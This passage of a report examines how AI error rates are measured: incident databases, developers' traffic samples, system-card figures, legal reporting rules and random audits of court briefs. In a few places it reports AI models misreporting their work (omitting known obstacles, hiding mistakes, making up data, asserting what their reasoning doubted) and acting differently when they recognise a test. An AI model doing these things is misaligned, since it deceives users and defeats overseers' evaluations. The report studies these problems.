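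Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 74 such flaws confirmed by April 2026. About 18 came from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026, including 35 from March. Either growing AI use or a change in how many programmers left the signatures in place could explain the rise.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, thinks the true number is 5 to 10 times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, he cites OpenClaw, which relies heavily on AI-written code and has more than 300 security advisories. Its developers removed most of the AI signatures, so the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases. The count for OpenClaw is too low by a factor of about 15 if AI caused every flaw, or about 7.5 if it caused half.

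That is useful evidence that signatures miss a lot, but OpenClaw isn't a typical project. Zhao chose it because he knew its developers used AI heavily and removed the traces. A better multiplier would come from taking a random sample of advisories and asking the programmers in confidence how they wrote the code.

Besides flaws with missing signatures, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* misses flaws whose fixes the researchers haven't found, because they need the fix to trace the flaw. On March 24, 2026, it listed 78 AI-linked flaws out of 46,831 advisories, but the researchers had found a fix for only 24% of those advisories, or about 11,200. If AI-signed flaws were equally common among the rest, there would be about 325 in total, before any allowance for removed signatures. Zhao's multiplier would raise that to roughly 1,600 to 3,300. The other advisories may be quite different,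 so this mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the untraceable cases.

The 78 flaws make up about 0.7% of the traceable advisories, while Claude Code alone wrote more than 4% of public commits on the code-sharing site GitHub in one month of early 2026. Many flaws reported today entered the software before these tools existed, and many flaws in recent AI-written code haven't been discovered yet, so the lower percentage doesn't show that AI-written code is safer.

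Researchers can't use the count to rank tools either. Claude Code appears most often, but Zhao says it always leaves a signature, while GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. A company that labels its tool's work can therefore make the tool look more dangerous than a competing tool whose work is unlabeled.

Some of the 74 may also be misattributed. The model that judges cause can make mistakes, and *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that programmers often mix AI-written and human-written code, which makes the source of a faulty line hard to identify. As in the court trackers, though, wrong attributions can inflate the count by only a limited amount.

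### What the news picks up and what it misses

Failures are more likely to enter these databases if they are easy to see, new, or embarrassing for a well-known organization. A fake photograph of an actor is public, and her agency has good reason to denounce it. If an AI tool gets a figure wrong in a small company's budget, the error may mislead only a few people, and they would not contact the press about it.

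The imbalance can be very large. If half of 100 failures in famous organizations' public work reached the news, but only one in a thousand of 100,000 failures in private work did, the databases would gain 50 entries from the public work and 100 from the private work. A third of the entries would then come from 0.1% of the failures, and someone who used the list to decide which risks matter most would focus far too much on the famous organizations.

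Failures also become less newsworthy as they become familiar. The first lawyers to cite invented cases made news around the world, but few editors would give the two-thousandth the same space. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some have declined as a share of the total. A theme's share may have declined because AI became safer in that area or because journalists lost interest.

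Famous failures can enter the OECD's list more than once. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Reporters first wrote about the Deloitte report in August 2025 and then about the refund in October, so one flawed report could have produced two entries unless the software linked the two stories.

Incident databases easily miss AI errors that surface late. By the time someone finds a mistake in a two-year-old document, its author may have left and the chat that produced it may be gone. The databases also miss failures that an organization blames on its staff. A company can discipline an employee for careless work without asking which tool they used, and the employee may prefer being thought careless to being known for hiding AI use.

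Companies also have a legal reason not to write their failures down. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that people who sue a company can often obtain its internal records, so a frank account of how its AI harmed someone may help them win. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would share what they knew, but he says this hasn't happened as he had hoped. Many companies do collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve a similar purpose without describing anything as harm. These could be far more informative than news stories, but the public rarely sees them.

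### Health care and the choice of denominator

Hospitals already track harm to patients, which gives medicine a better numerator than most fields, but choosing the denominator is difficult. Santoro's three candidates are AI outputs, clinical decisions in which AI gave advice, and patient encounters in which some AI system was active. Suppose a hospital had 10,000 patient stays with AI active, each with 300 AI outputs and five AI-assisted decisions, and 20 patients came to harm. The rate would be one harmed patient per 150,000 outputs, per 2,500 decisions, or per 500 stays.

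| Denominator | Number | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 3,000,000 | 0.0007% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 0.04% |
| Patient stays with AI active | 10,000 | 0.2% |

The last rate is 300 times the first. The middle rate is probably the most useful, because it counts the moments when AI could have changed a patient's care.

A hospital that logged these decisions would still miss a doctor who uses a personal phone to ask a chatbot for advice. If that advice harms a patient, the harm may become known while similar harmless uses stay hidden, as with AI-assisted court filings.

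Even perfect logs wouldn't establish whether AI caused the harm. Sick patients often get worse whatever their doctors do, so 18 of the 20 might have come to harm without AI. Santoro notes that finding out would require comparing them with similar patients whose doctors didn't use AI.

He also wants separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a serious problem. The hospital's overall rate of 0.2% could mean 0.1% for nine-tenths of its patients and 1.1% for the rest.

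### What drug side effects suggest about voluntary reports

Doctors have decades of experience with voluntary reports of drug side effects. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of such reports with the number of side effects researchers found or expected by other means, such as reading patients' charts. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported.

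If AI failures went unreported as often as side effects, the true number would be about 17 times the recorded one (1 / 0.06). But the middle half of the studies found underreporting rates from 82% to 98%, which give multipliers from about 6 to 50. A single multiplier would therefore give a false sense of precision, even if AI failures were otherwise similar to side effects.

AI errors probably go unreported more often than drug side effects do. A doctor who suspects a side effect usually knows which drug the patient took, because someone prescribed it, and reporting it doesn't mean admitting a mistake. A consultant who reports an AI error may have to admit to using AI and failing to check its work. The people who receive that work may not know AI was involved.

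### What the law requires, and of whom

Mandatory reporting could reveal failures that a company knows about but prefers to keep quiet. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

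Those reports were due to start in August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties to December 2, 2027, for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it has probably moved to those dates too. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

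California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law is aimed at catastrophes and near-catastrophes, such as a developer losing control of a model and someone getting hurt.

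Deloitte's invented book would fall below both laws' thresholds, as would nearly all the false citations in courts and journals. McGregor adds that nobody has yet built systems to collect, analyze and distribute such reports at scale. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define many kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps.

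Lowering the reporting threshold wouldn't be enough, because a developer can report only what it knows. Deloitte's in-house tool used OpenAI's models, but Deloitte ran it in a private cloud to keep prompts and answers confidential. OpenAI would have had no obvious way to learn that one of those answers had ended up in a government report. Even a developer that can read its users' chats sees only the draft, so it can't tell whether the user later removed an invented source or left it in the version sent to a client.

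When the EU law's high-risk rules apply, an organization that uses a high-risk AI system and identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider and the authorities. That could expose failures in hiring or medicine that the provider would otherwise never hear about. The duty won't cover someone who secretly uses an ordinary chatbot for work outside the high-risk categories. A rule for those cases would have to apply to the person who delivers the work, and would face the same problem as journals' disclosure rules, which most authors seem to ignore.

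### What a single entry can prove

AI incident databases are much better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The case of the Deloitte report shows that AI can cite books that don't exist even when it is only asked to format citations from a complete list of sources, a task that a careful manager might previously have considered safe. A firm can respond by comparing the formatted references with the original list, which takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if the failure is rare.

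Zhao notes that AI models tend to repeat the same mistakes, so someone who finds a security flaw in one AI-written program can look for it in thousands of others. The AI Incident Database lets people look up past incidents by what a system was meant to do and how it failed, which can help a team decide what to test before releasing a product.

Searching an incident database finds only failures that someone has recorded. A hospital that searches for a planned use of AI and finds no incidents can't conclude that the use is safe, because other hospitals may have had failures with it and told nobody.

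## Developers' samples of their own traffic

Lawyers, students and office workers can hide their use of ChatGPT from judges, teachers and employers, but not from OpenAI, which runs the model and often keeps the conversations. A developer can therefore check a random sample of its model's answers, including those that nobody complained about. Court trackers and incident databases can't draw such a sample.

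OpenAI has published error rates from tests of this kind. In August 2025, about 5% of answers from its GPT-5 reasoning model contained a major factual error. But these rates describe the model's answers before any user corrected them. Several of OpenAI's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, also use a different test that does not produce an ordinary error rate.

### Drawing and grading a sample

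*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a sample of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software first removed account identifiers and identifying details. The researchers then picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that point and had a GPT-5 model grade the next answer for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

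The researchers can grade the answer the user received, or have an unreleased model write a new one and grade that. The second method gives an estimate before release, which they can later compare with real answers. Both methods use real questions, which matters because models often recognize a test and may behave differently. When GPT-5.2 sorted conversations into tests and real use, it labeled 5% of the real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

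The grader found "fabricated facts", one of the 20 categories, in 322 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, or 0.3%. The share of answers with factual errors is probably much higher, because this category covers only answers in which the model presented something as true after its written reasoning indicated that it wasn't. An answer that cites an invented case doesn't count if the model's reasoning shows no doubt.

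Even the 0.3% is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the grader for this category has lower precision, meaning a larger share of its flags are false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, about 100 of the 322 flags would be false alarms.

Forecasts from regenerated answers are less reliable than samples of real ones. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 127 per 100,000, well under half the actual rate.

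### The published factual-error rates

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test for ordinary factual errors. OpenAI gave its models prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations" and left web search on. A grading model with web access then checked the answers for major and minor errors. The quoted phrase could describe real messages or close imitations, but the title of the results chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, suggests that they were real.

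| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The thinking model's two error rates are similar but measure different things. Every 100 answers contain about 34 wrong claims, but only about five of those answers have a major error. Most of the wrong claims must therefore be minor, unless the major ones are concentrated in a few answers. If errors occurred independently, about 29% of answers would contain at least one, major or minor.

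To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge claims that the grader had extracted from the answers, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agreement rate can't be used to correct the results, because the correction formula requires the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate separately. The people also couldn't catch errors in claims that the grader had failed to extract.

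The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with such a low error rate. In a random sample of 1,000 claims from the thinking model, the grader would reject 45. If people disagreed with the grader on 250, they must have rejected at least 205 claims that it accepted. OpenAI's description suggests the opposite, that people missed errors the grader caught. The claims they checked therefore probably included many more suspected errors than a random sample would.

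OpenAI published its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, in December 2025. According to the news site Aigazine, the card reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers had a major error. It also gave new figures for GPT-5 Thinking of 1.1% and 7.3%, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the August card. If Aigazine's numbers are right, the older model's rate of wrong claims fell by three-quarters between the two cards, while its rate of answers with a major error rose by half.

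Wrong claims fell by only about a quarter within the second test, although comparing the 4.5% in the first card with the 0.8% in the second would suggest that they had become more than five times rarer. A change in the prompts, the grader or the way OpenAI splits answers into claims could explain the discrepancy.

The choice of questions matters even more. Someone could truthfully quote GPT-5's error rate as 0.8% or as 40%, depending on the test. Human Progress, which reposted part of a Nature article, says that GPT-5 got 0.8% of claims wrong in long answers about people or places with search on, and 1.4% with search off. In a separate test without internet access, it got 39% of citations wrong. OpenAI reports that the thinking model answered 40% of short factual questions incorrectly without search.

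### Tests on conversations that users flagged

The hallucination test in the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI used the same kind of test for GPT-6 Astra in September and warned readers not to read the results as error rates in production, because the test's rates should be much higher. This kind of test is also the only hallucination test listed in the contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the October card for GPT-6.1 Terra.

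These flagged conversations have the same bias as a public tracker. A conversation enters the set only if the user noticed an error and reported it, so the set leaves out invented sources that nobody looked up.

The test can still compare models on questions that are known to be difficult. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the comparison can favor a new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 5% of questions wrong, but not the same questions. If both are tested on the old model's flagged failures, the old model would get all of them wrong and the new one only about 5%, even though they are equally accurate overall. The advantage is smaller if the flagged conversations come from several older models.

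### What users do with the answers

Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a serious error and users catch 80% of those errors. Then 1% of answers still contain a serious error when someone relies on them. If users catch only half, the share is 2.5%. The developer measures a model error rate of 5% in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

A developer can see some corrections in its own traffic, because some users write back that a case doesn't exist. But if one lawyer deletes an invented citation in a word processor and another files it in court, their chats may look identical.

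Newer models could make errors harder to catch. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the two models' card, which reports that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. If a model's error rate fell from 5% to 2.5% while the share of errors that users caught fell from 80% to 60%, the rate of uncaught errors would stay at 1%.

The surviving error rate is also a share of finished works, whereas a developer's error rate is a share of answers. If a report draws on ten answers and each has a 1% chance of leaving a serious error in it, about 10% of such reports contain one. Many other answers never end up in a document, because people also use chatbots for recipes and idle questions.

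Researchers could link chats to finished work to measure how many errors users catch. Sehgal and colleagues similarly matched donated ChatGPT histories with people's Prolific records. Another study could compare lawyers' AI drafts with the briefs they filed, though careful lawyers would probably be more willing to take part.

A developer could also estimate how many conversations ask for a legal brief or a list of scientific references. That would give a much better first estimate of the missing denominator than counting disclosures, even though the developer wouldn't know which drafts people filed or published.

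### Conversations missing from the sample

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, and traffic from the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

Much professional work falls into these gaps. A large law firm may have an Enterprise account or use a legal tool built on the API, and a lawyer who wants help answering an opponent's brief will often upload it. People hiding their AI use may also prefer Temporary Chats or opt out of data sharing, so concealment can affect even the developer's sample.

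The error rate could be higher or lower among excluded users than among those in the sample. Suppose the sample represents 40% of all use and has an error rate of 5%. If the rate for the other 60% is anywhere from 2% to 10%, the overall rate is between 3.2% and 8%.

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer receives none of the conversations. The developer's samples could therefore miss some of the worst results, since the model that did worst in the Thai legal test was a small open-weight one.

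A grader can't assess some answers from the conversation alone. With web access, it can look up when a law took effect, but it can't check whether a summary of a private meeting is accurate. Counting uncheckable answers as correct makes the error rate too low, while leaving them out limits the rate to facts that can be checked. The grader might also mistake a real court decision for an invented one because the text is behind a paywall.

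The results also depend on when the sample was taken. For the typical category that Williams and colleagues tracked, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes in what people ask or OpenAI's updates to the instructions it gives the model could cause this.

### What outsiders can do with public chats

Outside researchers can't normally see private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public dataset, WildChat, as a substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had newer models generate new responses to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those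 in private traffic.

The average estimate was within roughly a factor of three of the real rate. That is good for data two to three years old but too imprecise for many purposes, since a true rate of 5% could come out as 2% or 15%. The estimates were much worse for six categories, including fabricated facts, that are connected with tool use and longer tasks. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they are a poor stand-in for a week of work on a brief.

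WildChat does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. They acknowledge that this judge may rate other OpenAI models too highly. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Published results from Petri, a testing tool built by Anthropic, are better evidence for the ranking because they put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. Both rankings measure misbehavior in general, so neither shows which model makes the fewest factual errors.

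### The incentive to publish good figures

A developer sells the model it evaluates, chooses the prompts and the grader, decides what counts as a major error, and can leave a bad result unpublished. Published rates therefore probably make the model look somewhat better than it is, even if every number is accurate.

OpenAI has nevertheless published results that make it look bad. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, which are useful examples but don't give a rate. OpenAI's move to flagged conversations is also hard to explain as an attempt to look good, because it produces higher error rates. OpenAI may have wanted harder questions because the old ones no longer separated its models well, which is the reason it gives for replacing an older test of disallowed content.

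Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and methods before looking at the results, which made it harder to change the analysis to suit the outcome. They later found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favored their method. With the correct rate, their forecasts were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change from one model to the next. They reported the error and its effect themselves, and outsiders without the private data would have had little chance of noticing either.

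### What outside assessors could check

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

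These terms might allow the assessors to check an error rate, but their past work suggests that they prioritize more serious problems than an invented citation in an ordinary answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of risks such as long-running autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says its GPT-5.6 assessment covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

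Checking a published rate would not take long. An assessor could rerun the grading with another company's model, then have people examine a random 1,000 answers. If 5% of those contained a major error, the 95% interval would run from about 3.8% to 6.5%, enough to show that a published figure of 2.5% was too low. Protecting privacy would be harder, because users who let OpenAI improve its models with their chats may not have agreed to let another organization read them.

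The developer might also object to publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The newer agreements give assessors more independence, but OpenAI could still try to treat an error rate as confidential. Even a delay could make the result much less useful, because OpenAI releases models quickly. It published cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026, so a rate held back for three months could describe a model that many people had already stopped using.

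## Random audits: how they work and what one of court filings would need

OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's answers, but not the briefs lawyers write with them. Charlotin's tracker covers briefs, but only those in which someone noticed a problem. A random audit of court filings would fill this gap. Auditors would pick briefs at random, look up every citation, and count all the errors they found, including those that opponents and judges had missed. Tax authorities and hospitals have run similar audits for decades. They found far more problems than ordinary reporting had, but also learned that auditors miss many.

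### Tax returns

Ordinary tax audits can't show how much income people hide, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) mostly picks returns that look suspicious. The IRS therefore also examines a random sample through its National Research Program, which covered about 46,000 individual returns for tax year 2001. Each sampled return represents many others, so the IRS can weight the results to produce estimates for the whole country.

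Nearly half of the resulting estimate is tax that no examiner found. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the examiners' findings for 2014 to 2016 implied that individuals underreported their taxes by $145 billion a year. The IRS then raised the estimate to $278 billion to account for what its examiners had missed. The extra $133 billion is more than a quarter of the gross tax gap, the $496 billion a year that individuals and businesses owed but did not pay on time. GAO noted that the IRS had never analyzed the causes of this undetected underreporting.

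### Estimating what the examiners missed

The IRS makes the adjustment with detection-controlled estimation, a method that the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed around 1990. It models the violation and its detection together. Let F be the probability that a taxpayer broke the rules, given what the return looks like, and G the probability that the examiner notices a violation if there is one. Then:

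chance that the examiner reports a violation = F × G

chance that the examiner reports nothing = (1 − F) + F × (1 − G)

The second formula has two parts because an empty report can mean an honest taxpayer or a violation that got past the examiner. F depends on the taxpayer, for instance on how much of the income comes from a business. G depends on the examiner, for instance on experience. The statistician looks for the versions of F and G that make the examiners' actual reports most probable. (The tax version also has to model how much income is missing, not just whether any is.)

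Comparing examiners shows how much each one catches relative to the other, but not the true rate of briefs with invented cases. Suppose two examiners each check 10,000 randomly assigned briefs, and one finds invented cases in 100 briefs while the other finds them in 60. Because the briefs are alike on average, the weaker examiner catches about 60% as many as the stronger one. The counts would be the same if 1% of briefs were bad and the stronger examiner caught them all, or if 2% were bad and the stronger examiner caught half of them and the weaker one 30%.

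The method therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that the best examiners catch nearly everything or that F and G follow particular mathematical curves. Different examiners must also receive comparable returns. If the best examiners get the most dishonest taxpayers, the model will overestimate their skill. Even with comparable returns, comparing examiners can't reveal what all of them miss. The IRS warns that its estimates don't fully represent offshore income and digital assets.

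The IRS is still working on the method. GAO reports that the IRS planned to use its latest research in estimates due in summer 2026. Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* describes the new estimates as late.

A court audit could avoid much of this difficulty by measuring G directly. The auditor would insert invented citations into copies of some briefs before the checkers saw them, then count how many the checkers found. Because the auditor would know where every planted error was, the count would also show how many the checkers missed. Legaltech Hub's *AI Writes the Brief, AI Checks the Brief. What Could Go Wrong?* is therefore too pessimistic in calling the failure rate of citation checking "nearly impossible to measure". Its reason, that missed errors tend to surface only by chance, applies only to errors that nobody planted.

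### Medicare claims and hospital charts

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people, draws a random sample of claims each year and asks doctors and hospitals for the medical records behind them. Reviewers decide whether each payment followed the rules. They count a payment as improper if the records don't justify it or never arrive, so providers can't escape the audit by ignoring it. The improper payment rate is not a fraud rate, because it includes care that patients needed and received but that was poorly documented. An auditor of court briefs would similarly have to decide how to count citations that nobody can find.

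Hospital chart review is closer to what a court would need, because it combines a quick screen with expert confirmation. In a method called the Global Trigger Tool, trained nurses and pharmacists scan a patient's chart for clues, such as an abnormal lab result or an antidote. They look more closely at each clue they find, and a doctor must sign off on the review.

*‘Global Trigger Tool’* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared this method with two cheaper ones on 795 randomly chosen patient records from three large American hospitals. The cheaper methods were voluntary reporting by staff and the Patient Safety Indicators, which automatically search the codes that hospitals assign when patients leave.

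| Method | Harmful events found | Sensitivity at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

The paper is best known for finding that harm may be ten times more common than earlier measurements showed. That figure compares chart review with the other methods combined. Chart review found nearly 90 times as many cases of harm as voluntary reports alone. All three hospitals had well-established safety programs, so neglect is unlikely to explain why there were only four voluntary reports.

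The sensitivity figures (the share of harmed patients each method identified) come from a review of every available record at one of the hospitals. Without that review, nobody would have known that the trigger method itself missed about one harmed patient in 20. Even the review could find only harm that someone had written down.

Applying the multiplier of 90 to other hospitals or years would be a mistake. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), traced harm from an earlier review of Medicare patients' records back to the hospitals' own systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 events were absent from those systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. In 2012, HHS OIG had found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events.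 Estimating actual harm from recorded harm would thus have meant multiplying by about seven in the 2012 study and by two or three in the later one. The later study also counted harm picked up by hospitals' other surveillance systems, not just incident reports, which may partly explain why its multiplier is so much lower than 90.

Much of the remaining gap came from how staff defined harm. For 46% of the missed events, staff said they hadn't considered the event to be harm. An auditor of briefs would need to decide in advance whether a real case cited with the wrong volume number counts as an invention or a typing error, and whether one such error makes the whole brief a failure.

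### Drawing the briefs

At least one audit of court documents already exists. Ash (2026) opens *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings* by asking what a careful check of a thousand recent documents would find. A sample that size can reveal a common problem but is too small to measure a rare one precisely. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case, a random sample of a thousand would include about ten of them, giving a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

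With n briefs and a true rate of p, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 2,000 briefs and a rate of 1%, this gives 20 flawed briefs and a margin of 0.44 percentage points either way. The table uses a formula that works better for rare errors, so its intervals are slightly higher.

| True share of flawed briefs | Expected number in 2,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.03% to 0.4% |
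| 0.5% | 10 | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 3% | 60 | 2.3% to 3.8% |

The total number of briefs hardly affects a sample's precision, so a sample of 2,000 would describe the roughly 200 million filings in Clio's estimate about as precisely as it would describe 200,000. Measuring change takes a larger sample. An auditor would need about 4,700 briefs from each of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

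A bigger practical problem is getting a complete list of filings to sample from. Federal filings are all in one government system, PACER. An audit would have to draw from PACER itself, because the free archive CourtListener's federal collection depends on what users have uploaded. But Hicks points out that the vast majority of American cases are in state courts. CourtListener will soon add filings from courts in five states. Until such collections are much larger, an audit could give a good estimate for federal courts but very little information about state courts.

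The auditor also needs to know every brief's chance of selection. If an auditor picks cases at random and then takes one brief from each, a brief in a case with 20 briefs is one-twentieth as likely to be chosen as a brief that is the only one in its case, so long disputes will be underrepresented. The auditor can correct this by counting the brief from the 20-brief case 20 times. Shah and Levy's method for complaints picks a random day and then a random case from that day, so it similarly favors cases filed on quiet days unless the analyst applies weights.

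### Sampling some groups more heavily

Weights also let an auditor look harder where errors are more likely. Suppose people without lawyers write a fifth of all briefs and leave an invented case in 3% of them, while lawyers do so in 0.5%. The overall rate is

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%

A simple random sample of 2,000 briefs would include only about 400 by people without lawyers, and the margin of error for that group would be 1.7 percentage points. If the auditor instead draws 1,000 briefs from each group, that margin shrinks to 1.1 points. The sample then contains 35 flawed briefs, or 1.75%, which overstates the rate for all briefs because people without lawyers, whose briefs are flawed more often, are overrepresented. Weighting each group by its actual share of all briefs brings the estimate back to 1%.

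This reduces the overall figure's margin of error only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.41 points. The main benefit is a fairer comparison between groups, which the trackers can't provide.

Auditors can still use trackers to decide which groups to sample more, such as the solo lawyers and small firms that make up most of the cases Stanford CIS analyzed. If this leads them to sample too many small firms, the estimate will be somewhat less precise, but it won't be biased as long as the weights are right.

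### Which errors software can find

An audit of 2,000 briefs with 30 citations each would cover 60,000 citations, which is a lot for people to look up, so it would start with software. Liu and colleagues built an AI agent on GPT-5 that gives an idea of what such software could find. To test it, they changed citations in excerpts from real briefs written before 2022 and added examples of models misstating what real cases had decided. Their May 2026 results differ somewhat from those in a later version of the paper.

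| Error | Share caught, Liu and colleagues, May 2026 | Share caught, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | Over 80% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 97.1% | Over 80% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| Misstated content | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| All errors | 82.8% | 84.4% |

The agent is weakest on page references, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the tested agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

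The agent's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 60.5% in Liu and colleagues' May version and 55.0% in the later one, where only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, was correct in 76.1% of its flags but caught only 62.8% of the errors. The GPT-5 agent is probably the better choice for an audit in which people confirm every flag, because they can discard false alarms but won't see errors the software missed.

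The near-perfect results for nonexistent cases may somewhat overstate the agent's ability. Liu and colleagues made up these citations by naming series of law reports that don't exist, while a chatbot usually names a real series. A realistic fake citation will often point to a page where another case begins, though the agent did well on those too.

An audit could therefore measure invented cases now, and altered quotations fairly well, but it could not yet rely on software to decide whether a real case supports the argument. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with 14 model setups, giving each the passage and the text of the cited page or case. Nearly all citations to the wrong case were easy to spot. When Verma changed only the page number in citations from briefs, the models caught between 52% and 83% of the errors and wrongly flagged between 5% and 52% of the valid citations.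 When asked to check the page more strictly, the models caught more errors but also flagged more valid citations.

### False alarms and missed errors

Even a small false alarm rate per citation becomes a large one per brief. If software wrongly flags 1% of good citations, the chance that it flags a clean brief with 30 citations is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

In the sample of 2,000, it would flag about 515 of the 1,980 clean briefs, so at least 96% of the flagged briefs would be clean. People would have to confirm every flag before counting it, as with reference lists in scientific papers.

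The real figure could easily be higher. About a tenth of the citations that Liu and colleagues collected were missing from CourtListener. In the test, the GPT-5 agent flagged a quarter of the correct but missing citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. At the GPT-5 agent's rate, these citations alone would produce a false alarm rate of about 2.5% per citation, which is enough to flag 53% of clean briefs. Appellate briefs also cite more cases than the example assumes. The ones in this collection cited at least 87 on average, and with that many citations even a 1% false alarm rate would flag 58% of clean briefs.

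Screening whole briefs with AI would not work for checking whether the cited cases support the argument. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false alarm rate on briefs in Verma's test, but at 5.4% per citation, it would still flag 81% of clean briefs with 30 citations. It would make more sense to draw 2,000 single citations at random and have lawyers read the cases. If 5% were misrepresented, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. The lawyers would sometimes disagree. When three legal analysts judged the same ten citations from briefs, they were unanimous on eight. The auditor would also need citations from before ChatGPT for comparison, because lawyers overstated cases long before they had AI.

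Missed errors are harder to deal with than false alarms. Suppose the software catches 18 of the 20 briefs with invented cases, and people recheck 300 of the roughly 1,470 briefs it didn't flag. They will probably find nothing, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, so as many as 15 flawed briefs could remain among the 1,470. The auditor would know only that the sample contained between 18 and 33 flawed briefs.

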